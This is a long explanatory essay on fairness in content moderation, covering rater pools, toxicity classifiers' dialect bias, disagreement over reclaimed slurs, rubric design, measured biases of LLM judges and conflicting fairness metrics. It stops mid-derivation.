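To see what more realistic teams would do, Chen and Lee modelled four pools: the US population, people who said they had moderated something online, people who said they hadn't, and Reddit's moderators, about three-quarters of whom are men. With the population pool, women's protection was 17.5% and men's was 14.9%. With the Reddit pool, women's protection fell to 12.1%, while men's was 15.0%. Black readers' protection ranged from 10.6% to 13.5% and was lower than any other racial group's in every pool. LGB readers'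 protection ranged from 9.3% to 11.4%, compared with 14% to 18% for everyone else.

Chen and Lee also ran a version in which five team members voted on each comment, and a model estimated the votes of members who had never rated it. The table shows how many percentage points of protection each group of readers gained or lost when another pool replaced the population pool.

| Readers | People with moderation experience | People without it | Reddit's moderators |
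|---|---|---|---|
| Women | −2.2 | −1.4 | −5.0 |
| Men | −0.9 | −0.6 | −0.8 |
| Black | −1.2 | −1.3 | −2.0 |
| White | −1.4 | −0.8 | −3.0 |
| LGB | +0.1 | −0.3 | −1.2 |
| Not LGB | −2.0 | −1.2 | −3.4 |

These results only partly support the study's main claim that pools resembling real moderators widen the gaps between groups. Women do lose much more than men under the Reddit pool, but the gap between LGB readers and others is widest under the representative pool. That makes sense, because 22% of the people with moderation experience were LGB, and matching the population would cut that share by more than two-thirds. A pool that mirrors the public is fair in that everyone has an equal chance of a seat, but it also guarantees that a small group will be outvoted. With five votes per comment, LGB readers caught up with others only when LGB people held about 70% of the seats, and Black readers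 caught up with white readers only when Black people held about 60%.

The measure has a serious gap because it gives no weight to people whose comments are removed, even wrongly. Suppose a group rates four comments 0, 1, 1 and 2, for an average of 1. Removing the comment rated 2 lowers the average to 0.67, so protection is 33%. Removing the two comments rated 1 as well raises protection to 100%, even if the group would have been happy to keep both. Removing the comment rated 0 does lower protection, but only because harmless comments bring down the average. A higher score can therefore mean that a pool recognised a group's concerns, or just that it removed more comments.

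The results for smaller groups also rest on few ratings per comment. Only 48% of the comments had any rating from a Black respondent, and only 12% had two or more. So for about three-quarters of the comments with such a rating, one person represented all Black readers. When the simulation also picked that person as the moderator, it compared their decision with their own toxicity rating, and people tend to remove what they find toxic. This probably exaggerates how well members of a group protect each other. The version with estimated votes reduces the problem, although Chen and Lee adjusted its model using the same sparse ratings. The results for women are more reliable, since 82% of comments had ratings from at least two women.

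Being outvoted may only partly explain the low protection of Black and LGB readers. Both groups rated the same comments as more toxic than other readers did, but their removal decisions followed their own toxicity ratings less closely. Some may have found a comment toxic and still preferred to leave it up. Careless answers would also weaken the link, and Chen and Lee report no repeat ratings that could distinguish between these explanations.

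### The cost to speakers

A stricter pool of raters doesn't necessarily help a group whose posts a scorer often misreads. In 2019 Sap and colleagues reported that toxicity classifiers built by academics flagged African-American English too often. If most raters don't know a dialect, they may take friendly phrases in it for rude ones, and the classifier will learn to do the same. A vote of 25 such raters only makes the misreading more consistent. Raters who know the dialect could correct this misreading, though they couldn't settle a clash of values.

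Later tests found similar problems in Perspective. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the service. Jigsaw's own early tests had shown that Perspective scored "I am a gay man" as toxic, and the company published the failure and ran a public competition to fix it. Other researchers later found that Perspective flagged African-American English, LGBTQ content and reclaimed slurs too often, and missed much of the hate aimed at marginalised groups. It scored an abusive Hindi word at 0.10 and the same insult in English at 0.97.

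The papers don't establish what caused the dialect gap. Jigsaw never documented who its raters were, so outsiders can measure the gap but can't tell whether it came from the choice of raters, their instructions or the comments they saw. Hartmann and colleagues consider this one of the drawbacks of relying on a company's tool.

For Black users, the two kinds of failure can occur together. Chen and Lee cite a 2024 study by Cinoo Lee and colleagues, which found that both algorithms and ordinary users disproportionately flagged posts in which people described their own experiences of racism. Black users who saw such posts suppressed felt a weaker sense of belonging. If a platform responded to Chen and Lee's simulation by removing more of what Black readers find toxic, it could raise its protection score while silencing more Black speakers.

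Outsiders will no longer be able to run new tests on Perspective after it closes at the end of December. Hartmann and colleagues have saved its scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets so that others can keep studying them.

Perspective's judgments may outlast it, because Google, DeepMind and others have used it to filter the text on which they train language models. This filtering removes a disproportionate amount of African-American English and LGBTQ writing. A model trained on less of a community's language will probably be worse at judging it, so an LLM judge could repeat some of Perspective's mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues didn't test whether current LLM judges do.

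### People in the same group disagree too

One remedy is to let members of the affected group judge the language that concerns them. Reclaimed slurs are a natural test case because outsiders have used them as insults, while some of the people they target now use them with pride or affection. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) chose 100 online texts for each of three slurs, one against gay people, one against Black people and one against women. They recruited 21 raters from the targeted groups, mostly through professional networks in AI, and asked each rater seven questions per text, such as whether the slur was derogatory and whom it addressed.

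The average alpha across the questions was 0.15 for the anti-gay slur, 0.06 for the anti-Black slur and 0.21 for the slur against women. Chance and colleagues treat 0.80 as high. The question closest to moderation was whether a model should report the text as hate speech. Alpha on that question was between 0.17 and 0.20 for all three words when raters imagined the author belonged to the targeted group.

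When raters imagined an outsider using the anti-Black slur, alpha fell to −0.06. They may still have mostly agreed. If nearly everyone would report nearly every such text, expected disagreement is tiny, and a few stray answers are enough to push alpha below zero.

Interviews with seven of the raters help explain the differences. One trans interviewee didn't feel entitled to the anti-gay slur, because they thought of it as a word that gay men who aren't trans had reclaimed. The study's criteria made this person an insider, though they didn't consider themselves one. Readers also disagreed about a post saying that women "want a lemonade moment", which one recognised as an allusion to Beyoncé and another thought was nonsense. More context would have resolved the second case but not the first.

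The study is too small to estimate what any of these communities thinks, and its authors don't claim that it does. They report six raters for two of the words and nine for the third, but are inconsistent about whether the third is the slur against women or the anti-gay one. They also picked texts that another classifier had scored as either highly toxic or not toxic at all, and gave the raters no training. Still, 21 people are enough to show that members of the same group can disagree. In a simulation like Chen and Lee's, adding a seat for an LGB moderator adds one person's opinion, and another LGB person might have voted the other way.

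Chance and colleagues also compared their raters with Perspective. For each text, they took the share of raters who would report it and subtracted Perspective's score for "identity attack". For the anti-Black slur, the average gap was 0.42 when raters assumed a Black author and only 0.14 when they assumed an outsider. Perspective scored every text containing that word at 0.40 or higher. So a Black user quoting a song lyric would have been treated much the same as a stranger using the word as an insult.

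The researchers conclude that Perspective generally scores posts as if an outsider were speaking, but the evidence for this comes mostly from one word. For the anti-gay slur, the two gaps were almost identical (0.31 and 0.30), and for the slur against women, Perspective's scores were slightly closer to the verdicts for an insider. Some of its errors were unrelated to who was speaking. It gave a high score to a post about smoking 20 cigarettes at once because the writer had used the British slang word for cigarettes.

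The size of the gaps is also uncertain. Subtracting a score from a share of raters makes sense only if a score of 0.7 means that 70% of people would object. Perspective's documentation encouraged that reading, but Hartmann and colleagues say the scores don't correspond to agreement among raters, because Jigsaw scaled them to an artificial set of comments that was half toxic. The difference between 0.42 and 0.14 is more informative than either number, because both use the same scores and only the raters' answers differ.

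### Agreement about what to remove, but not how much

Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory interparty disagreement*, found more agreement than most people would expect about how to handle hateful posts on social media. In December 2023 they asked 3,357 Americans what they would do about such posts if they ran a platform. Each participant read four descriptions of posts that varied at random in the group they targeted, the poster's party and occupation, and their severity, which ranged from criticism through incivility and dehumanising language to incitement.

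Democrats and Republicans had largely the same priorities for removing posts. Both were more likely to remove posts against Black or Jewish people than posts against white people, and both removed more as the language got worse. Neither was harder on posters from the other party. The main exception was that only Democrats prioritized removing posts against Palestinians over posts against white people.

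Participants also guessed what a typical member of each party would do, and they were often wrong about the other party. Democrats underestimated how often Republicans would remove posts attacking Black people, and Republicans underestimated how often Democrats would remove antisemitic ones. Moderators who believe the other party wants the opposite may therefore give up on a shared standard too early.

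But the parties differed on how much to remove. Democrats were roughly 10 to 20 percentage points more likely than Republicans to take down most kinds of post, and almost 25 points more likely when the language was dehumanising. *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts* (Appel, Pan and Roberts, 2023) found a similar gap for misinformation. Even when Republicans agreed that a headline was false, they were half as likely as Democrats to want it removed. The divide isn't only American. *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences* (Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2026) reports that link from a 10-country experiment.

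Solomon and colleagues also gave participants an easier task than a moderator's. Participants read that a post was uncivil or dehumanising, so they didn't have to work that out from its wording. Most of the disagreement about the "genius" reply is over that step. The result is therefore better evidence that people rank known offences similarly than that they would agree on what counts as an offence.

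Even when people rank posts the same way, a majority vote can turn a moderate difference in strictness into a very large difference in labels. Suppose 65% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans would remove a post. A panel of 25 randomly chosen Democrats would vote to remove it about 94% of the time, and a panel of 25 randomly chosen Republicans about 31% of the time. The 20-point gap in opinion becomes a 63-point gap in labels, and a scorer trained on the Democratic panel's labels would learn that removal is the correct label for a post the Republican panel would usually leave up.

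## What biases does a scoring rubric carry?

Even if the news forum had a panel of raters that every member accepted, the owner would still have to give a rubric to the panel, or to an LLM judge used in its place. Changing that rubric can change whose posts are removed, even when the raters and comments stay the same.

### Criteria, wording, scale, weights and cut-off

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, sorts rubrics by how finely they divide a judgment. A holistic rubric produces one overall verdict, an analytic rubric gives a separate score for each of several qualities, and an atomic rubric reduces every criterion to a yes-or-no question. Suppose the owner picks an analytic rubric for two of the forum's rules, "be civil" and "stay on topic", with one score from 0 to 4 for insult and another for straying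 off topic.

The choice of criteria introduces bias before any comment is scored. Under this rubric, a comment can lose points for being rude or irrelevant but earns none for being informative, so a rude correction of a dangerous error scores no better than a comment that is merely rude. The wording of the criteria also matters, because a rater asked whether a comment "insults another member" will look at the writer's words, while a rater asked whether it "would make a member feel insulted" has to imagine a reader's reaction.

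A rubric's scale can also introduce bias. Adding up scores treats the step from 0 to 1 as equal to the step from 3 to 4, although the first may separate a neutral remark from a tease and the second an insult from a tirade. A single score can also combine different judgments. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) found this in a benchmark where models judge whether everyday actions are acceptable, unacceptable or neither under a culture's norms. "Neither" depends on whether a norm applies, while the other two answers depend on whether the action conforms to it. When the prompt named only a country, models were near chance on whether a norm applied but well above chance on conformity, and the combined score hid the difference. On a forum, an insult score of 0 could likewise mean that a reply is polite, or that it appeared in a channel where members may insult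 each other.

The weights and the cut-off turn the scores into a decision. Comment X calls another member an idiot but stays on topic. Comment Y, posted under an article on schools, complains at length about parking and takes a mild dig at the author. The owner multiplies each score by a weight, adds the results, and removes any comment whose total reaches 2.5.

| Comment | Insult | Off-topic | Total with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total with weights 0.3 and 0.7 |
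|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 4 | 0 | 2.8 (removed) | 1.2 (stays) |
| Y | 1 | 4 | 1.9 (stays) | 3.1 (removed) |

The raters agree completely about both comments, but the weights still determine which one is removed. If w is the weight on insult, X totals 4w and Y totals 4 − 3w. X is removed if w is at least 0.625, Y is removed if w is at most 0.5, and both stay if w is in between. The owner could study the forum's history to learn how often each kind of comment drives people away, but would still have to decide whether losing one insulted newcomer is worse than boring fifty regulars.

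The cut-off also reflects a decision about how much harm justifies removing a comment. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, lowering it to 1.5 removes both comments. The owner could also remove both without adding the scores, by removing every comment that scored 4 on either criterion. That is closer to how people usually read a list of rules, since staying on topic doesn't excuse calling someone an idiot.

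### How "polite tone" can stand in for dialect or class

Suppose the owner finds "insult" too negative and replaces it with "polite tone". Raters and models can't observe politeness directly, so they look for signs of it, such as "please", hedged criticism, standard grammar and an absence of swearing. People pick up these habits from their schooling, their jobs and the place where they grew up, and they are a poor guide to goodwill. "Nah, you ain't read it" may be friendly, but it shows fewer of these signs than "One wonders whether the member has found time to read the article", which is probably contemptuous.

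The criterion works against any group whose members use these signs less often than other equally friendly people, even if the rubric doesn't mention the group and the owner never thought of it. Someone who swears cheerfully with workmates all day will lose points that an office worker keeps. The toxicity classifiers that flagged African-American English too often made this general kind of error, whatever the cause.

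A rubric works better if it names the conduct it penalizes. "Mocks or belittles another member" would catch an elegantly worded sneer and give raters less reason to mark down dialect, particularly if the rubric includes harmless examples in several ways of speaking. A forum that still wants formal prose for its own sake could write "use formal English" and defend the rule openly, since members can see whom it would put off.

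### Asking for facts instead of a verdict

An owner who is tired of arguing about values might try to keep them out of the rating. Raters would answer factual questions, such as whether a comment contains obscene language, and a program would apply the rule.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, tested whether asking people which prohibited features an item has gives the same result as asking whether the item breaks the rule. They invented four codes, covering dress, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and forum comments. Each code prohibited three features. For comments, these were threats, obscene language, and negative remarks about sensitive characteristics such as race or religion. One group of participants said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule, and the researchers counted a violation if a participant answered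 yes to any of the three. Another group read the rule, said whether the item broke it, and then marked which features were present. Each code had 2,000 items, and 20 people judged each item in each condition.

The factual questions produced more violations under all four codes. The average gap was between 15 and 20 percentage points for meals and dogs, and under 8 points for clothes and comments. The two groups' answers differed significantly on 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments, so the effect was weakest in the setting closest to moderation. When the researchers gave the factual group more context, by telling them that the question was whether a comment was "respectful", the share of comments with a significant difference rose to about 10%.

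Some of the gap could arise because a person who answers three questions has three chances to say yes by mistake. Someone who makes that mistake 5% of the time on each question would report a false violation 14% of the time. But people who judged violations were also less likely to report the individual feature, for 11 of the 12 features. They might have been avoiding an answer that contradicted the verdict they had just given. The researchers checked this by asking a subsample about the features first, and found no significant difference.

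Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give a commenter the benefit of the doubt when judging whether a comment broke a rule, because wrongly finding a violation could harm the commenter in a way that wrongly describing the comment would not.

The difference also appears in models trained on the labels. The researchers trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested them against people's verdicts on violations. Under all four codes, classifiers trained on factual labels were less accurate and produced more false positives than those trained on verdicts. On average, accuracy fell about as much as it did when 20% to 40% of the training labels were corrupted, or when 50% to 95% of the data was discarded. For comments, training on verdicts improved accuracy by about 5.5%, compared with 2.1% for switching to a larger model, though these results varied a lot between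 training runs.

Calling these extra removals errors assumes that the lenient verdicts, which favour speakers, are the right standard. A reader who has to see the doubtful comments might prefer the factual labels, and Balagopalan and colleagues leave open which way of judging is correct. Developers should disclose the question that raters answered, and test the scorer on answers to the question it will have to decide. Perspective's raters, for example, judged toxicity, which Chen and Lee's respondents treated as a separate question from removal.

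No direct replication seems to have followed. The nearest later work, *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), compared language models' descriptive and normative verdicts ("equal" or not) on scenarios in six domains, including content moderation. Qwen3-32B changed its verdict between the two framings in 36% of scenarios, 21% in one direction and 15% in the other. Framing can therefore change an LLM judge's verdicts without producing the consistent leniency that Balagopalan and colleagues found in people.

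### What exam boards know about raters

Examiners have faced a version of this problem for much longer than moderators have. Two examiners can use the same rubric and give the same essay different marks, and researchers in educational testing have named the usual patterns of disagreement.

Severity, a rater's tendency to mark everything harshly, appears even where there is little room for opinion. Eckes (2020) analysed the marks that ten raters gave to 200 candidates' short answers in a listening test and found significant differences in severity, though smaller ones than writing or speaking tests usually show. On the forum, a rater who scores every insult one point higher than colleagues do would raise comment Y's score from 1.9 to 2.6 under the first set of weights, and Y would disappear.

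In the halo effect, a general impression spreads to scores that should be separate. A rater annoyed by the word "idiot" might also give X a 3 for being off topic. X would then total 3.3 under the second set of weights, which the owner chose so that scoring would be relaxed about insults.

Central tendency is a rater's reluctance to use the ends of the scale. If a rater scores every 4 as a 3 and every 0 as a 1, comment X totals 2.4 under the first weights and comment Y totals 2.4 under the second. Neither comment is ever removed, even though no score is off by more than one point.

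Exam boards can estimate and correct some of these effects with the many-facet Rasch model, to which Eckes (2009), in *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement*, gives an introduction. The model predicts how likely a rater is to give one score instead of the score just below it:

ln(P_k / P_{k−1}) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

Suppose raters score comments for civility from 0 (abusive) to 4 (entirely civil). P_k is the probability that a particular rater gives a particular comment the score k, P_{k−1} is the probability that the rater gives it k − 1, and ln is the natural logarithm. θ is how civil the comment is, δ is how hard it is to score well on this criterion, and α is the rater's severity. τ_k is the threshold for the step from k − 1 to k. Each step has its own threshold because raters may give a 3 readily but almost never give a 4.

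If a comment has θ = 1, the criterion has δ = 0, and the top step has τ₄ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 1.5 for a lenient rater with α = −1. This rater is about 4.5 times as likely to give a 4 as a 3 (e^1.5 ≈ 4.5). For a severe rater with α = 1, the right-hand side is −0.5 and the ratio falls to about 0.6. With enough ratings, the exam board can estimate each rater's α and work out what the candidate would have received from an average rater. The German paper *Evaluation von Beurteilungen* calls the results "fair measures".

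The model's scores are fair if raters are all looking for the same thing. The model has a single θ for each text, so it assumes that all raters perceive the same underlying quality and differ only in how strictly they mark it. That may be close enough for essays, but members of a forum disagree about whether a comment is civil in the first place.

If Ann tolerates sarcasm but hates swearing, and Ben has the opposite taste, Ann might give a sarcastic comment a 4 and a comment with swearing a 1, while Ben does the reverse. Each rater then averages 2.5, and so does each comment. A Rasch model fitted to these scores would estimate that the raters are equally severe and the comments equally civil, so it would adjust nothing. The disagreement would appear only in the residuals, the differences between actual and predicted scores.

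Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, average the sizes of the residuals for each item to find cases that remain hard to judge after the model has accounted for severity. They warn that a large average may reflect disagreement among raters or structure missing from the model. Analysts can add terms for interactions, such as Ann's particular strictness about swearing. This would describe the disagreement better, but the owner would still have to choose between Ann's standard and Ben's.

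### LLM judges have severities too

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applied the examiners' methods to 12 language models, each of which scored 977 Brazilian practice essays from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 189 points below them. All 12 correlated with the human scores about equally well (between 0.47 and 0.56), because a correlation ignores a constant difference in strictness. A developer who chose a judge by correlation wouldn't notice its severity. On English essays that two trained people had marked, the two people's averages differed by about 1% of the scale and the models' averages by 15% to 33%.

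Newer models' scores weren't reliably closer to people's. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered scores by 133 points, while moving from one version of Amazon's Nova Lite to the next raised them by 125. A forum could therefore keep the same rubric and cut-off but start removing different posts when its supplier updates the model.

Sunkavalli also found that asking a judge for the same score several times made the result more stable but not more accurate. Subtracting the judge's average error, estimated from 100 essays with human scores, helped a lot. With a pass mark of 600, the harshest of the cheap models had wrongly failed 56% of essays, and the correction cut this to 10%. But it also wrongly passed another 16%, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result. Re-scoring a fixed set of 20 essays after each update was usually enough to detect a change in severity, although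 the smallest of the five changes needed about 100.

The correction requires a human standard to correct toward. For essays, Sunkavalli could use marks from an essay-correction platform. A forum owner who corrects the judge with 100 scored comments makes it as strict as whoever scored them, so the owner still has to decide whose judgments should count.

There is less evidence on how severely models judge violations of social norms. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) reports that open-source models overestimated how wrong a situation was, while closed models other than Claude came close to people's ratings.

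Sunkavalli's first comparison suggested that the models were at least as prone to the halo effect as trained people, but a second, in which both scored the same essays, found no sign that the models were more prone to it. Scoring each criterion in a separate request roughly halved the effect in the cheaper models. A forum with two criteria could do this at little cost.

*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of central tendency. Four models scored 597 clock drawings by older people, a common screening test for dementia, from 0 to 5. The set had about 100 drawings for each score, but GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet all gave too few 0s and 5s and too many 1s and 4s. GPT-5 was within one point of the human score 92% of the time, but that measure can miss this bias because it accepts a 1 for a drawing that humans scored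 0, or a 4 for one they scored 5. Showing GPT-5 five examples of every score didn't remove the effect, and neither did taking the medical terms out of the prompt.

This may not apply to comments. Sunkavalli found that models squeezed scores towards the middle on two of four sets of English essays, didn't on a third, and spread them out on the fourth. A forum owner would have to check how the scorer behaves on the forum's own comments.

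A panel of LLM judges doesn't solve the problem of contested cases either. Cong and colleagues compared eight human raters with 17 small language models on 1,600 news summaries. The two groups' estimates of quality correlated at 0.37, but their estimates of which judgments were hard correlated at only about 0.15. Using only the human experts and the larger models raised the correlation for quality to 0.69 but left the correlation for difficulty just as low. If the same holds for comments, LLM judges may all give the "genius" reply the same score while people disagree about it.

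### Changes that ought to make no difference

Human examiners rarely care whether 5 means "excellent" or 1 does, provided someone tells them. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested whether LLM judges are the same. They reversed the numbers on a rubric, left all the descriptions alone, and converted the new scores back to the old scale (on a five-point scale, by subtracting them from 6). Because a model may not repeat its own scores even with identical instructions, they also ran the original rubric twice. The bias is the extra disagreement:

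bias = agreement between two identical runs − agreement between the original and the reversed run

On news summaries, Gemma-4-31B repeated its own score 97.7% of the time but matched it only 80.8% of the time after the reversal, a bias of 16.9 points. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, 34 of 35 combinations showed some bias, and in 30 the bias exceeded the two points the researchers allowed for noise.

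GPT-5.4, the newest OpenAI model tested, did better than the older GPT-4o mini on all five benchmarks. On news summaries, its bias was 4.2 points, compared with 24.9 for GPT-4o mini. But on a ten-point scale, its bias was still 15.5 points. Larger models weren't always steadier, since the large version of Qwen3.5 did worse than a smaller version on four benchmarks. Averaging the scores from both directions brought the judges slightly closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 comparisons, but it also doubles the cost.

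The order in which a rubric lists its scores can also bias the judge. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) had six open-weight models score stories, summaries and chatbot answers from 1 to 5, and rotated the list of score descriptions so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A judge that ignored the order would therefore have picked each position 20% of the time. On news summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5% of the time. GPT-OSS-20B favored the first position, while GPT-OSS-120B was nearly neutral.

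The order of the criteria in a prompt also affected the scores in 58 of 60 tests. Moving a criterion to a different place in the list changed its average score by as much as 0.8 points on the five-point scale. If listing "insult" second instead of first lowered X's insult score by that much, X's overall score would drop from 2.8 to 2.24 and X would stay up.

Telling the models to ignore the order of the options had almost no effect, and raising the temperature had almost none either. Two worked examples, one for each end of the scale, reduced the bias by about a third. Averaging over ten different orders improved agreement with people. Three orders gave 70% of that improvement, while asking ten times in the same order gave 8%. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues didn't test closed models, so their results don't show whether the strongest judges have the same bias.

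### Changes that ought to make a difference

A more basic test is to reverse a criterion's meaning and see whether the verdict reverses too. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,000 medical conversations from a benchmark whose criteria clinicians wrote. They kept each chatbot answer the same and had a language model turn the criterion into its opposite. The judge's verdict flipped as expected for only 16.8% of one chatbot's answers and 32.2% of another's. When they instead kept the criterion and swapped an answer that met it for one that didn't, the verdict flipped in 37.7% of pairs.

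An owner with such a judge could change "no insults" to "insults are welcome" and find that most verdicts stay the same. However, the judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model much less capable than those available to platforms in late 2026. The reversed criteria may also not have been exact opposites of the originals. For example, an answer that gives no dose would rightly fail both "names the correct dose" and "names a wrong dose". The researchers checked the reversed criteria by hand, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it.

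Other evidence suggests that models do respond to a rule's content. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) reports that models' verdicts on rule violations shifted with the prompt's wording and the scale's labels, but still followed both the text and the purpose of the rule. The low flip rates are therefore a poor estimate of how a better model would do, but they are a reason to run the reversal test on any judge a forum plans to use.

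Recent models do show a related problem when they receive many rules at once. In *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) asked six judges, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, to check 500 conversations against 57 rules from OpenAI's guidelines for its own models. Each judge checked the rules one at a time and also all together. For 65% to 79% of the rules, depending on the judge, the verdicts differed significantly between the two settings, and the judge was almost always more lenient when it saw the full list. In one conversation, a chatbot told a parent that melatonin was generally safe for a ten-year-old. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke a rule against regulated advice when it saw only that rule, but found no violation when it saw all 57.

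The researchers also compared each judge's verdict on the whole list with the verdict implied by its separate answers. These conflicted for roughly 10% to 30% of conversations with two rules, and for 40% to 80% with all 57. Part of that rise is expected, because one false alarm among the separate answers is enough to create a conflict, and with a 1% false alarm rate per rule, 57 rules would produce at least one 44% of the time. The shift towards leniency on individual rules is harder to dismiss. It resembles what Balagopalan and colleagues found in people, who reported more violations when they answered piece by piece than when they judged the whole, although nothing shows that the causes are the same.

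Making a judge answer rule by rule before its overall verdict reduced the conflicts for three models and increased them for two, including Claude Haiku 5.5. Extra training and a rewritten set of rules both helped. In the training experiment, Liao and colleagues trained a model to bring its overall verdicts into line with its separate ones, but they consider it equally valid to adjust the separate verdicts instead. The owner of a forum with eight rules has the same choice. Checking one rule at a time will probably remove more posts than checking all eight together, and the owner can't determine which is right from consistency alone.

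### Is it still better to write the rubric down?

Chen, Han and colleagues argue that explicit criteria make an assessment "transparent and decomposable". Their argument is strong when the alternative is a classifier that scores a comment by its similarity to other comments. The person who wrote comment Y can look at the weights, calculate that equal weights would still have removed the comment, and argue that no forum should treat a complaint about parking as worse than an insult. Another member can point out that "polite tone" will count against people who write as they speak. Neither could object as precisely to a toxicity score of 0.55. Researchers also need the written rubric, because without it they would have no scale to reverse or criteria to reorder.

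But the rubric exposes only the choices that somebody wrote down. It shows the weight of 0.7 for insult but not why a model gave "genius" a 3. If the model would have given it a 2 with the options in another order, the author could read the whole rubric without finding the cause of the removal. Balagopalan and colleagues warn that splitting a judgment into facts and a rule may create "a false promise of objectivity". A total of 2.8 against a cut-off of 2.5 can look like a measurement, but it depends on five decisions by the forum's owner.

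A published rubric is most useful when the owner also publishes the weights and the cut-off, and shows that the judge follows the rubric. To test this, the owner could run a few hundred old comments through the judge after separately reversing the scale, reordering the criteria, and turning one criterion into its opposite. The first two changes should leave nearly all decisions as they were, and the third should change many of them. If the judge passes, members would have good reason to argue about the rubric, because changing it would change what the forum removes.

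## What do fairness metrics show when the right answer is disputed?

A scorer that follows its rubric can still remove more harmless comments from one group of members than from another. To check, the forum's owner could have raters label a sample of each group's comments and then count the scorer's mistakes. Researchers have proposed several ways to compare the counts, and most depend on who labeled the comments.

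### Four criteria and two rater pools

Suppose groups G and H post 100 comments each, and the scorer removes 30 from each group. Rater pool A finds 20 violations in each group, all of them among the removed comments, so the other 10 removals in each group were mistakes. Pool B's labels differ only in accepting 10 of the H comments that pool A called violations. These might be sarcastic replies like "genius", which pool B considers normal banter in H. By pool B's labels, H posted only 10 violations, and 20 of its 30 removals were mistakes.

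| | G, either pool | H, pool A | H, pool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (share of comments that are violations) | 20% | 20% | 10% |
| Removal rate | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| True positive rate (share of violations removed) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| False positive rate (share of acceptable comments removed) | 10/80 = 12.5% | 10/80 = 12.5% | 20/90 = 22.2% |
| Positive predictive value (share of removals that were correct) | 66.7% | 66.7% | 33.3% |

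Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal removal rates. It needs no reference label, so the scorer passes whichever pool the owner asks.

Equalized odds requires equal true positive and false positive rates across groups, and calculating these rates requires a reference label for each comment. The scorer passes with pool A's labels but fails with pool B's. Under pool B's labels, members of group H lose 22.2% of their acceptable comments, while members of group G lose 12.5%.

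Predictive parity requires equal positive predictive values (PPV, another name for precision). It also needs a reference label, and the scorer again passes under pool A and fails under pool B.

Calibration requires that, among comments with the same score, the share of violations be the same in both groups. Suppose the scorer gave 0.67 to every comment it removed and 0 to the rest. By pool A's labels, about two-thirds of the comments scored 0.67 are violations in each group. By pool B's labels, the share is two-thirds for G and one-third for H.

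So the scorer meets all four criteria under pool A and only demographic parity under pool B, although no score or removal has changed.

Demographic parity doesn't depend on the raters' labels, so nobody can dispute it by questioning the raters, but it also ignores which comments the scorer removes. A scorer that removed G's 30 rudest comments and 30 of H's at random would still pass. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers the criterion well suited to hiring and admissions, where an institution may want or need to accept groups in equal proportion, but hard to justify for predicting crime. It is also hard to justify for moderation if one group really does break the rule more often, which the owner can't find out without labels.

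### Why the criteria conflict

The other measures are linked by arithmetic. If p is the base rate and TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates, then

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

To see why, take a group with N comments, of which pN are violations. The scorer removes TPR × pN of those violations. For every correct removal there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones, so the number of false positives is TPR × pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N acceptable comments gives the false positive rate.

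For G, the formula gives 0.2/0.8 × (1/3)/(2/3) × 1 = 0.25 × 0.5 = 12.5%. For H under pool B, it gives 0.1/0.9 × (2/3)/(1/3) × 1 = 1/9 × 2 = 22.2%.

Chouldechova used this formula to show that if two groups have different base rates, a scorer with equal PPVs can't also have equal true and false positive rates, except in trivial cases, such as when it never makes a false positive. Suppose the owner accepts pool B's labels and wants to raise H's low PPV to 67% while still catching every violation. The scorer could then remove only 15 of H's comments, 10 correctly and five wrongly. H's false positive rate would be 5/90, or 5.6%, and G's members could complain that theirs was more than twice as high. If the owner equalized the false positive rates instead, the scorer would wrongly remove about 11 of H's comments along with the 10 violations, and its PPV for H would be only 47%.

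The best-known example of this conflict is COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that among defendants who didn't reoffend, COMPAS rated black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Northpointe, its developer, replied that the scores satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova showed that both findings were correct and that predictive parity made some imbalance in the errors unavoidable, because the recorded reoffending rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Matching the false positive rates while keeping the PPVs equal would have meant missing about 70% of the black defendants who did reoffend.

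Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores, without assuming a cut-off, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. They considered three fairness conditions. The first is that scores are calibrated in a stronger sense than Chouldechova's, so that, for example, 70% of each group's comments scored 0.7 are violations. The second is that acceptable comments have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that violations do too.

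A little algebra shows the difficulty. Let x be the average score of acceptable comments and y the average score of violations. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, so py + (1 − p)x = p. Rearranged, that is

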